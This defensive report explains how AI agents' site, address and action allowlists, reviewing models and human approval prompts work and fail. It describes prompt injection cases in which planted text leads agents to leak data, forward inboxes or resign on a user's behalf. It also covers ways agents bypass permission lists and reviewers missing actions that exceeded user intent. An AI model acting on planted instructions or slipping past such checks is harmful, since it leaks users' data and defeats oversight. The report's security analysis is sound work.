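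Wildcard entries can be unsafe from the start. An entry such as *.example.com permits every subdomain, which is reasonable if one company controls them all, but cloud companies give subdomains to their customers. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of *.amazonaws.com, which a developer might add so that an agent can reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud. An attacker can become an Amazon customer in a few minutes and then create a folder whose address matches the same entry.

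PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but this one is easy to confirm because Anthropic's Trusted list includes *.amazonaws.com. It also includes *.googleapis.com, which covers Google's cloud storage. The number of entries on a list is a poor guide to how much it permits, because one of these wildcards may allow access to content from more strangers than all of the list's single-company entries together.

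PromptArmor recommends listing the exact host the agent needs. This works when the customer's name is part of the host, although someone must add an entry whenever a project starts using another folder. Google's storage service also accepts addresses that put the folder's name after a host shared by all customers, storage.googleapis.com. An entry for that host allows traffic to every customer's folders, and only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can tell one customer's folder from another's.

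## Site and address lists computed for each task or request

A general browsing agent needs different sites for almost every task. In January 2026 Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model open websites and click on things in Chrome. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported one of Google's examples, in which the agent compares prices on several airline and hotel websites for a family trip. The sites it needs depend on the destination. A short fixed list would leave out most small hotels, and a list of every hotel in the world would let the agent visit thousands of sites unrelated to the trip.

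Google and OpenAI both have software build the list while the agent works. Chrome judges which sites are relevant to the task, mainly so that a deceived agent can't act on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI looks up each web address before ChatGPT fetches it automatically, so that the address can't be used to leak private data.

### Agents and the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, is the browser rule that keeps origins apart. It applies to tabs as well as to frames, the areas of a page that show content from elsewhere. If someone has their bank and a dubious quiz open in separate tabs, the quiz's scripts can't read the bank balance.

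The policy restricts scripts but not people, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can move text in much the same way. It reads one site, keeps the text in its history and may later type some of it into another site. The browser doesn't block this, because no script has read data across sites.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle this. They made harmless test pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes, put them on different domains, and asked each agent about them in late January and early February 2026.

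| Browser agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
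| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that can type and can read a frame from another site can carry data out of that frame. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet can all do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that test data could be stolen on Atlas in both directions, from a frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame. The second direction worries them more, because it would let a malicious advertisement take content from the page that displays it. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

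The other three agents with both abilities refused to follow the instructions on the test pages. This is only mildly reassuring, since the researchers used simple instructions and did not try to develop better ones. However, OpenAI declined their report about Atlas because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and the study does not establish how often a real attack would succeed. It does show that the separation between sites in these browsers, which used to depend on a fixed rule in the browser's code, now depends on how well a model resists planted text.

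The study, which Microsoft partly funded, criticised Microsoft's Edge as the only browser whose agent freely read several tabs from different origins. According to the University of Washington news release, Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study but also the most limited. It could summarise a page but could not order a product.

Agents also move data between sites when nobody is attacking them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and type the summary into a text box there. If the page has a frame from another site, the agent may include the frame's content in the summary and so give it to the wrong site. The researchers tested five agentic browsers and six language models, mostly on artificial pages that paired ten kinds of source with five kinds of destination. They found such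 leaks in all five browsers, with and without attacks.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, two lists of origins that Google Chrome compiles for each task. The model that plans the task proposes an origin, and a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant. The agent can only see content on read-only origins, but can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a frame's origin is in neither list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model, so the agent shouldn't see most advertisements.

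*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google article for business customers, mentions a task that suits this design. A recruiter's agent scans public profiles on a professional networking site and creates candidate files in the company's applicant tracking system. The list for this task can let the agent only read the networking site, but both read and write in the tracking system. If somebody plants an instruction in a profile, the agent may write nonsense in a candidate's file, but it can't post the company's confidential files on the networking site.

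The gating function does not see page content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. For visits to new sites, Chrome uses a variant of its User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that receives only a description of the proposed action and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. Chrome runs this check when the agent chooses a new site or when a page sends the browser to one, so it can approve the bow tie shop's payment company during the order.

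An attacker still has some influence over the gate, because the planning model that proposes origins has read the page. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose bowties-payments.example, the gate has to judge an origin whose name the attacker chose to sound relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the judgement holds up against malicious input.

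Even small error rates add up when a task needs several sites or an attacker can try many domains. If the gate wrongly refused 2% of the sites that tasks need, and its errors were independent, about 10% of five-site tasks would run into a refusal (1 − 0.98⁵). If it also wrongly approved 2% of attackers' sites, an attacker who could submit 20 different domains would have about a 33% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.98²⁰). Real errors won't be independent, since one model judges all the names, and Chrome can hand control back to the user after repeated refusals.

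Chrome has another check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. A model can write private data into a web address, so Chrome lets it write only known public addresses. OpenAI's check uses the same idea.

### What Google has released

The first release was simpler than the full design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google needed to see how the limits affected people's tasks before it could get the balance right.

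This simplification could make the recruiter's task less safe. If the recruiter is logged in to 20 sites, an unrestricted agent could carry data along 380 routes (20 × 19), counting each direction separately. The full design leaves one, from the networking site to the tracking system. If Chrome instead puts both sites in a single read-writable set, it leaves two. The extra route is the dangerous one, because it leads from the tracking system's confidential files to the networking site, which strangers can read.

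Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins in the Washington tests, run around the launch of auto browse. One would expect this from a release without the read-only set, but the tests weren't designed to check whether the set was missing, and the gate might have classified the frames as relevant.

It is unclear whether Google has added the second, read-only set, because neither of two later statements from the company mentions it. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was tuning its defences based on real-world use of auto browse. In August, Berschadski wrote that Google was extending Chrome's separation of sites by limiting agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task".

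In one version of the source code for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a switch for enforcing a blocklist that Chrome downloads is on by default. Two other switches are off by default: one for confirming visits to new origins, and one that makes Chrome compare whole sites instead of origins. Google can override these defaults for users, so a given browser may behave differently. A company that plans to rely on the read-only set should ask Google whether it is active.

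### Sites that always need the user's approval

Chrome keeps a separate list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and prompts the user to confirm before the agent goes to one of them. Parker describes this as a deterministic check against a list, so a cleverly written page can't make Chrome skip the confirmation.

The list works like a blocklist, except that Chrome lets the user decide whether to open a sensitive site. Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether when it began testing Claude for Chrome, so the agent couldn't help with a bank transfer even if the user wanted it to. Chromium's code also has a setting that makes the browser refuse to open sensitive sites instead of asking the user.

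A list of this kind omits sites its maintainers haven't heard of. A large bank is easy to include, but a village clinic with its own appointment page may not be on the list, and the agent could then open its site without asking. The relevance check would still apply, but it would be little help if the user had asked for an appointment at that clinic and the agent then did something else there.

### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

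OpenAI's check targets leaks in which a model is tricked into adding private data to a web address. The user may see nothing, because the request can go out in the background while ChatGPT loads an image or previews a link.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on a list of well-known websites. Many legitimate sites have addresses that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, because people use many sites besides the most popular ones, and users who see constant warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

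OpenAI uses a list of exact addresses, built by a crawler that records public web pages much as a search engine's does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent must try another website, or the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

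An address that was public before the conversation, and independently of it, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The crawler may well have recorded the page for a green silk tie at bowties.example, but it will almost certainly not have recorded the same address with the user's street and house number added to the end. A domain list would treat both addresses the same because they share a domain.

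Checking exact addresses also helps when a trusted domain changes hands. OpenAI's check would very probably have stopped the leak through Salesforce's expired domain, even if nobody had noticed that the domain had expired, because no crawler could have seen an address containing those customers' details.

A crawler can compile such a list, which nobody could write by hand, but the list will always lack some harmless addresses. A search on a shop's website often creates a new address, a museum may have published a page with its new opening hours since the crawler's last visit, and a crawler can't see most pages behind a login. The check therefore works better for research, where the agent can usually find the same fact on another page, than for errands that depend on one particular page.

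OpenAI's objection about warnings also applies to its own check, because unverified links produce warnings too. OpenAI reduces their number by sometimes telling the agent to find another way, and its March 2026 account of prompt injection defences describes the cases that reach this stage as rare. By then the company was applying the check, which it calls Safe Url, to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The warning can also show the user exactly what information would be sent, and deciding whether to send it is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar website is trustworthy.

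OpenAI claims that the check guarantees only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address it fetches. It explicitly does not promise that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, concludes that the check limits leakage through addresses but does not eliminate it.

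People with especially sensitive data can choose a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, this keeps live browsing requests from leaving the company's network. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that the setting turns off agent mode and Deep Research, and that search results may be out of date. It also warns that planted instructions can still reach the model through stored pages or uploaded files, and that data could still leak through connected apps. The setting doesn't affect Codex's network access.

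### Asking whenever data would change sites

Wang and colleagues propose a third approach, SOPGuard, which tracks where data came from instead of listing sites. When the agent reads a page, the browser labels the data with the page's origin. Anything the model writes using that data inherits the label. Before the agent types text into a page, the browser compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

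When the researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the rate of violations in their tests fell to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant difference in how well the agent completed them. The zero rate follows largely from the design, because a browser that stops every transfer between origins will have no unauthorised ones as long as its labels are right.

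Real users would have to answer SOPGuard's questions. The recruiter's agent copies data from one site to another for every candidate, and SOPGuard could interrupt it each time, whereas Chrome's sets would permit the whole task after two decisions. The policy also treats www.example.com and example.com as different origins, so a transfer within one company's website can trigger a question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or obey security warnings, and became less careful when they were often asked for permission. SOPGuard seems best suited to data that rarely needs to move, such as card numbers and medical records.

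### Where each design goes wrong

| Design | What it lists or labels | Who decides | What the decision uses | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Origins for one task | A gating model | The user's goal and the proposed origin, without page content | Approving an unrelated site or refusing a needed one |
| Chrome's sensitive-site list | Banks, medical sites and the like | Google, then the user | The site's address | Missing obscure sensitive sites |
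| OpenAI's address check | Exact public addresses | A crawler's index, then sometimes the user | The full address | Stopping harmless new pages, and fetching public pages with harmful text |
| SOPGuard | Data, by origin | The user | The labels and the destination | Careless approval |

Unlike a gating model, which can assess relevance but may get it wrong, OpenAI's check can't take relevance into account. If an attacker publishes a page full of planted instructions and the crawler finds it, the address becomes as acceptable as any other public address. However, the check is predictable, because the same address and index always give the same result, and no wording on a page can change it.

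Using both therefore makes sense, as Chrome does for web addresses that its model writes. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send the user's home address to a stranger's server, the gate may block the server as unrelated to ties. If the server gets past the gate because its domain name looks plausible, the address check can still refuse the request, because the crawler has never found a web address containing that data.

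An agent's memory is harder to cover. Near the end of the Washington tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from past conversations and from pages on different sites. Chrome with Gemini also shared chat history between tabs. Chrome tracks its origin sets separately for each session, so a fact remembered from last week's bank visit could reach today's shopping task even though the bank is on neither of today's lists. Labels could in principle deal with this, but only if they stayed attached when the agent condensed its memories.

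Neither the origin sets nor the address check prevents misuse of a site that the task needs. The agent can't order from the bow tie shop unless the shop is read-writable, and the shop's review form is at a public address, so an agent that posts the user's home address as a review could pass both checks.

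## Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

A developer who wants an agent to be able to buy a tie at bowties.example but not post a review there needs a list of actions as well as a list of sites. Developers write such lists for the tools an agent may call, the commands it may run, and the kinds of web request it may send. Kim and colleagues grade agents by their actions, from only answering, to also retrieving information, to editing files or running commands. Agents higher on that scale are both more useful and riskier, and an action list lets a developer limit an agent to a level in between.

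### What the entries look like

A tool call is the easiest action to check because it has a name and labelled arguments. To email Alice, the model writes something like `send_email(to=alice@example.com, body=...)`, and the software that runs the tools can compare the call with the list before sending the email. An entry on the list may allow the whole tool or set conditions on its arguments.

A command is a text instruction to the computer. In Claude Code, the entry `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent look through a project's history with git, a program that tracks changes to code. Bash is the tool that runs commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, when a line joins several commands, Claude Code splits it into parts and runs it without asking only if every part is permitted.

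A web request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. An entry can permit GET and refuse all other methods, but HTTPS hides the method from a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic.

| List | Example entry | What the enforcement point sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `send_email`, only to Alice | The tool's name and arguments | What the tool's own code does |
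| Commands | `git log *` | The text of the command | What the program does once it starts |
| Requests | GET only | The method and address, after decryption | What the server does in response |

An agent can get around one list through a gap in another. Anthropic warns that limiting Claude Code's page-fetching tool to certain domains doesn't prevent network access if the agent can also run commands, since command-line programs can download pages. The operating system's sandbox covers this case better. The University of Vermont explains to its staff that Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs, while the sandbox also limits every program that a command starts.

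### One name, several effects

The command `find` lists files, but with the argument `-delete` it deletes them. An allowlist entry that covers every git command lets the agent read a project's history, but also discard uncommitted work. Program allowlists have the same problem with interpreters, because an allowed interpreter can run scripts that aren't on the list.

Sometimes even the full command reveals little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although anyone who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

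Clicks are harder to control with lists of permitted and forbidden actions. *Building Browser Agents* describes software that numbers the buttons and links on a page so that the model can ask for "click 5". Element 5 might add an item to the basket, pay for it, delete the customer's account or publish a review, but a rule about the click tool can only be based on the number. The browser could look up the button's label, but the site's owner chose the label and can change it at any time. Some developers therefore restrict which elements of a page an agent may use.

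### Rules on arguments

If the bow tie shop offered agents an ordering tool, the user could permit `place_order` only for orders of up to two items, under £60 in total, delivered to the user's home. These conditions would block the order for four hundred ties and the one addressed to a stranger. The tool for posting reviews would not be on the allowlist, so the agent couldn't use it.

Someone has to choose each condition, and each will sometimes block a legitimate order. Postage might take the total to £62, or the user might be buying ties for four groomsmen. If each of the three conditions allows 98% of legitimate orders, up to 6% of those orders will fail at least one. The user then has to edit the policy or place the order by hand.

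Conditions on commands are harder to write because they have to match text. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. A rule meant to let the download program curl contact only GitHub won't match a valid GitHub request if the options come before the address, or if the address starts with https where the rule has http. A missed match on an allowlist leads to an unnecessary question for the user, but on a blocklist it means the ban doesn't apply.

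In Claude Code, a ban can depend on the value of a single argument, but a permission generally can't, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. Bans also override permissions, as they do in GitHub's firewall, so a company that bans all commands for Amazon's cloud can't make an exception for the one that lists stored files.

### Requests that only read

An agent limited to read-only web requests can still change data on some websites. HTTP, the standard for web requests, classes GET as a safe method, meaning that the sender isn't asking the server to change anything. But each website is responsible for following this rule, and some don't. A link in an email that confirms a subscription often uses GET, and a badly built site may delete a record when somebody follows a link. The standard warns site owners against this because search engines and other software follow links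 automatically.

A GET-only rule also blocks some harmless reading, because many sites send long or complicated searches by POST.

The larger problem, as with Codex's limit on request methods, is that a request to read something can also send data out. A 2,000-character URL can hold the user's home address, a card number and a short letter, so a rule that allows only GET requests needs to be combined with a limit on destinations.

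Rules that let agents read local files also have exceptions. Claude Code runs a built-in list of commands without asking because it treats them as read-only, including `ls`, which lists files, and `cat`, which displays them. It still asks when `find` would delete something, and when the agent moves to another folder and runs git there, because git can run scripts stored in that folder. Whether reading is safe also depends on what else the agent may do. Displaying a file of passwords changes nothing on the computer, but it puts the passwords in the model's context, and a later request could send them elsewhere.

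### How vendors changed their command lists

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to let people run commands automatically except those on a blocklist. Version 1.3, released in July 2025, replaced the blocklist with an allowlist, and Cursor Fan (2025), a fan site's summary of the changes, lists this as a security improvement. When a user complained that the agent had deleted a file without authorisation (positron, in *Executes commands without permission*), someone on Cursor's forum asked the user to compare the commands with the allowlist and said that the blocklist was being phased out.

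A command blocklist has to cover every way of writing a harmful command, and the same command can be written in many ways. Claude Code has both allowlists and blocklists, but Anthropic's documentation describes a blocklist rule as covering the form of a command that Claude usually writes, not as a security boundary around the program.

The next problem with allowlists was that users made them too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a permission for commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. If these last two figures are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a permission allowed almost anything to run. If they are percentages of the users who wrote permissions,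 about half did.

In 2026 the vendors turned to a second model to review agents' actions. OpenAI announced one for Codex in April (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). On 22 May Cursor retired its option to ask about every action, and a week later it made its own reviewer the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, calls on the allowlist run at once, other commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits, and the reviewing model judges the rest. Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most plans in August. It suspends any permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, so commands covered by those permissions also go to the reviewer.

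Blocklists have partly returned in this arrangement. Cursor's users can write instructions in plain English about what to block, and a sample file in *Auto-review Run Mode* includes an instruction to block changes to files outside the project folder, however the agent makes them. A ban on an effect is much harder to get around by rewording a command than a ban on specific text. But these instructions only make the model more likely to block an action, and Cursor acknowledges that the model sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow.

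### Policies written for one task

An allowlist broad enough for every task permits more than any single task needs. For example, an agent needs a tool for sending email when asked to write to Alice, but not when asked to summarise the inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a new allowlist for each task, with conditions on tool arguments, and ordinary code enforces it.

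In the Progent paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model then proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward it, and the agent then posts the summary.

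The planted text might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore checks each proposed change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison, so no wording in an email can affect the result. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

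Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Treatment of policy changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Keep the first policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Accept every change | 1.0% |
| Refuse every expansion | Slightly under 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

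With Progent in place and every change accepted, the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, a model that resists planted instructions better, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

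Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model writes before the agent has read anything a stranger could have planted. Accepting every change was even safer, probably because most changes removed permissions. A simpler defence in the same test removed whole tools and ignored their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

The policies took little human effort. For AgentDojo, the researchers wrote only a general permission for harmless read-only tools, and just 6% of the later changes were expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, that people make errors writing policies by hand, and that planted text could lead the system to relax its own rules. The comparison of policies answers the last objection unless the user approves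 expansions carelessly. That is a real weakness because legitimate and malicious expansions arrive in the same way, as when both Alice's email and the planted message called for new tools. The 0% in the table depends on a reviewer who can tell them apart every time.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's tie. It also doesn't yet cover agents that click on screens.

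### Asking a person about everything else

Most coding agents have long handled unlisted actions by asking the user, who nearly always agrees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company's August article puts the figure at 97%.

These approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. To test whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert a dangerous command and see whether they reject it.

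Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Six testers refused a command that auto mode had let through, so using both would have blocked 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

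Anthropic had a product decision to justify, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts. Even so, the correction for these problems would have to be very large for 13.6% to become good protection.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for another agent, Devin. Growing trust in better code could explain the rise, but the paper favours habit as the explanation because of how much effort reviewers put into their comments. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

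Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) set out to compare the two kinds of review in the same developers. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), the study surveyed 203 users, and 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

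Human oversight is limited by disagreement about risk as well as by attention. When reviewers for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) judged the risk of 125 agent actions, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also argues that a safeguard with five hundred questions a day may be less safe than one with five, because routine questions use up the attention that the dangerous one needs. In 80 of the 290 incidents in the study of mishandled files, users had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

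A tighter boundary can let an agent work with fewer requests for approval. Codex asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's limits, such as reaching a blocked address or editing a file outside the permitted folders, or when the action otherwise requires approval (OpenAI's *Auto-review*).

The figures from Anthropic's test suggest that limiting what an agent can do matters more than reducing the number of permission prompts. Suppose a person who sees few prompts refuses 17% of dangerous commands and approves the other 83%. If a sandbox also blocks nine out of ten dangerous commands, only 8.3% get through. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. The same paper warns that "always allow" buttons reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do.

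People may also do better when asked to approve a whole plan instead of a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down because of their approach, not because they were dangerous, but the rejections show that users read those plans.

A reviewing model doesn't tire, but it can still miss harmful actions. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users may have little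 or no control over how such a reviewer decides.

### A policy for sorting bug reports

Sorting reports is a good job for a short action list. In an interview with Zorz (2026), in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the company KloudStax recommends giving an agent that sorts support tickets its own identity, read access to the queue, and write access only to routing and labels. For a software project where anyone can report a problem (an "issue"), the policy might look like this:

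| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read or search issues | Allow, for this project's public issues |
| Add labels | Allow once per issue, from five: bug, feature, question, duplicate, needs information |
| Assign a team | Allow once per issue, from four named teams |
| Close an issue | Ask a maintainer |
| Post a comment, run a command, fetch a web page | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse |

A stranger's report might contain a hidden instruction to publish the project's passwords in a comment and close every other issue. The agent can't read the passwords or post the comment. If it tries to close the other issues, it has to ask a maintainer, who would notice the unusual number of requests. The agent can still mislabel the report and send it to the wrong team, but a person can reverse both mistakes in a few seconds.

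The limits on arguments also make it hard to smuggle much data out through this agent. Each issue can get any combination of five labels and one of four teams, which gives 2⁵ × 4 = 128 possible results. That is seven bits per issue, or roughly one character of text, whereas a free-text comment could hold a whole file.

The maintainers should check what the labels do before they adopt the policy. In some projects, adding a particular label starts an automated workflow, and a label that triggers a software release doesn't belong on the list. The maintainers also need to enforce the policy in the tools, because many issue trackers grant labelling, commenting and closing as a single permission.

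If the project receives 60 issues a day and the agent makes four calls for each, asking the maintainer about every call would mean 240 questions a day. If the agent tries to close one issue in ten, this policy would mean six, which is few enough that the maintainer might keep reading them.

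## Allowed sites that carry other people's content

The bug-sorting agent works on one honestly run site, but any stranger can file a report for it to read. Many of the sites that agents need also carry strangers' content. Allowing the bow tie shop, for example, lets the agent read strangers' reviews and post its own. Allowlists of script sources failed for a similar reason.

### Three questions about each permitted site

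People who write allowlists usually think about who owns a site. They also need to know what strangers can do there, and three questions cover most of it:

1. Can an outsider write something that the agent will read on the site?
2. Can the agent write there?
3. Can an outsider read what the agent writes?

An outsider is anyone except the user, the user's organisation and the site's owner. Writing means changing anything on the site, such as posting a comment, placing an order or deleting a file. If the agent can't write, the third question doesn't apply, which leaves six combinations.

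| Can an outsider write what the agent reads? | Can the agent write there? | Can an outsider read what it writes? | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | Mistakes or dishonesty by the site's owner |
| Yes | No | – | Misleading content |
| No | Yes | No | Unwanted actions, if something misleads the agent elsewhere |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unwanted actions and exfiltration, if something misleads the agent elsewhere |
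| Yes | Yes | No | Misleading content and unwanted actions |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Misleading content, unwanted actions and exfiltration |

Wherever the first answer is yes, an outsider can also plant instructions for the agent to carry out on a different permitted site.

Misleading content is the hardest of these harms to prevent because it doesn't have to contain an instruction. An agent might believe a fake review that describes a polyester tie as pure silk, just as a person might.

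Unwanted actions can do damage even if no outsider sees the result. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. A ban on emailing strangers wouldn't have stopped this, because the letter went to a colleague.

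To exfiltrate data, an attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a way to get the data out. OpenAI calls the first a source and the second a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The first question helps identify sources, and the other two help identify sinks.

### Private data and combinations of sites

Whoever maintains the list should also consider what the agent can see, because an agent without access to private data has none to leak. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. One of his examples is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which provided all three. It could read issues filed by strangers, access private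 projects, and propose code changes in a way that exposed information from those projects.

The three ingredients don't have to come from the same site. Data can leak through an allowlist when

- the agent has access to private data,
- at least one permitted site gets a yes to question 1, and
- at least one permitted site gets a yes to both question 2 and question 3.

The keeper therefore has to assess the list as a whole. Suppose an agent with access to private files may visit 50 sites. Outsiders can write on 12 of them, and on 5 they can read what the agent posts. An attacker then has 60 combinations of a way in and a way out (12 × 5). Removing one of the 5 still leaves 48, so the keeper has to remove all 5 to eliminate every combination. If the agent needs one of those 5 sites, the keeper can try to remove its access to private data instead. OpenAI recommends using its Atlas agent logged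 out when a task doesn't require an account, or logging in only to the sites that the task needs.

Willison's rule is about data theft, so it doesn't cover everything in the table. An agent with no access to private data can still delete a project or buy the polyester tie.

### Six common kinds of site

These answers assume a typical agent that is logged in wherever its user has an account.

| Site | Can an outsider write what the agent reads? | Can the agent write there? | Can an outsider read what it writes? | Harms that remain |
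|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code host | Yes: issues, comments and code | Yes | Yes, in public projects | All three |
| Package registry | Yes: packages and their descriptions | Only if it can publish | Yes | Misleading or malicious packages; also unwanted publishing and exfiltration if it can publish |
| Document service with public forms | Yes: shared documents and forms | Yes | Yes: the form's owner | All three |
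| Shop with reviews | Yes: reviews | Yes: orders and reviews | Yes: reviews | All three |
| Webmail account | Yes: incoming email | Yes | Yes: the recipients | All three |
| Static reference site | No | No | – | The owner's mistakes |

Several of these sites are on almost every programmer's allowlist. In its analysis of domains that companies often permit, PromptArmor points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. A company that allows npm so that its agent can download packages may also be allowing the agent to upload the company's data. Most agents only need to download packages, so a proxy or local copy of the registry that allows only downloads would block uploads without getting in their way. Removing the user's npm login is a weaker fix, because an attacker may be able to supply a different one.

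GitHub poses the same danger, since an agent could put private data in a public project. PromptArmor adds that attackers can store further instructions on GitHub for an agent they have already tricked.

A company can easily allow more than it intends when it permits a document service. Companies that use Google's office software often permit docs.google.com so that an agent can read their files. The same domain hosts Google Forms, which anyone can use to collect answers from the public, so the agent also gets access to questionnaires made by strangers.

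A webmail account is the most dangerous entry in the table. Anyone who knows the address can write to the agent, the agent can write to anyone, and the mailbox is full of private data, so this one site meets all of Willison's conditions. The keeper can reduce the risk with an action list that lets the agent draft emails but leaves sending to the user. An attacker could still have the agent delete messages unless the list also forbids deletion.

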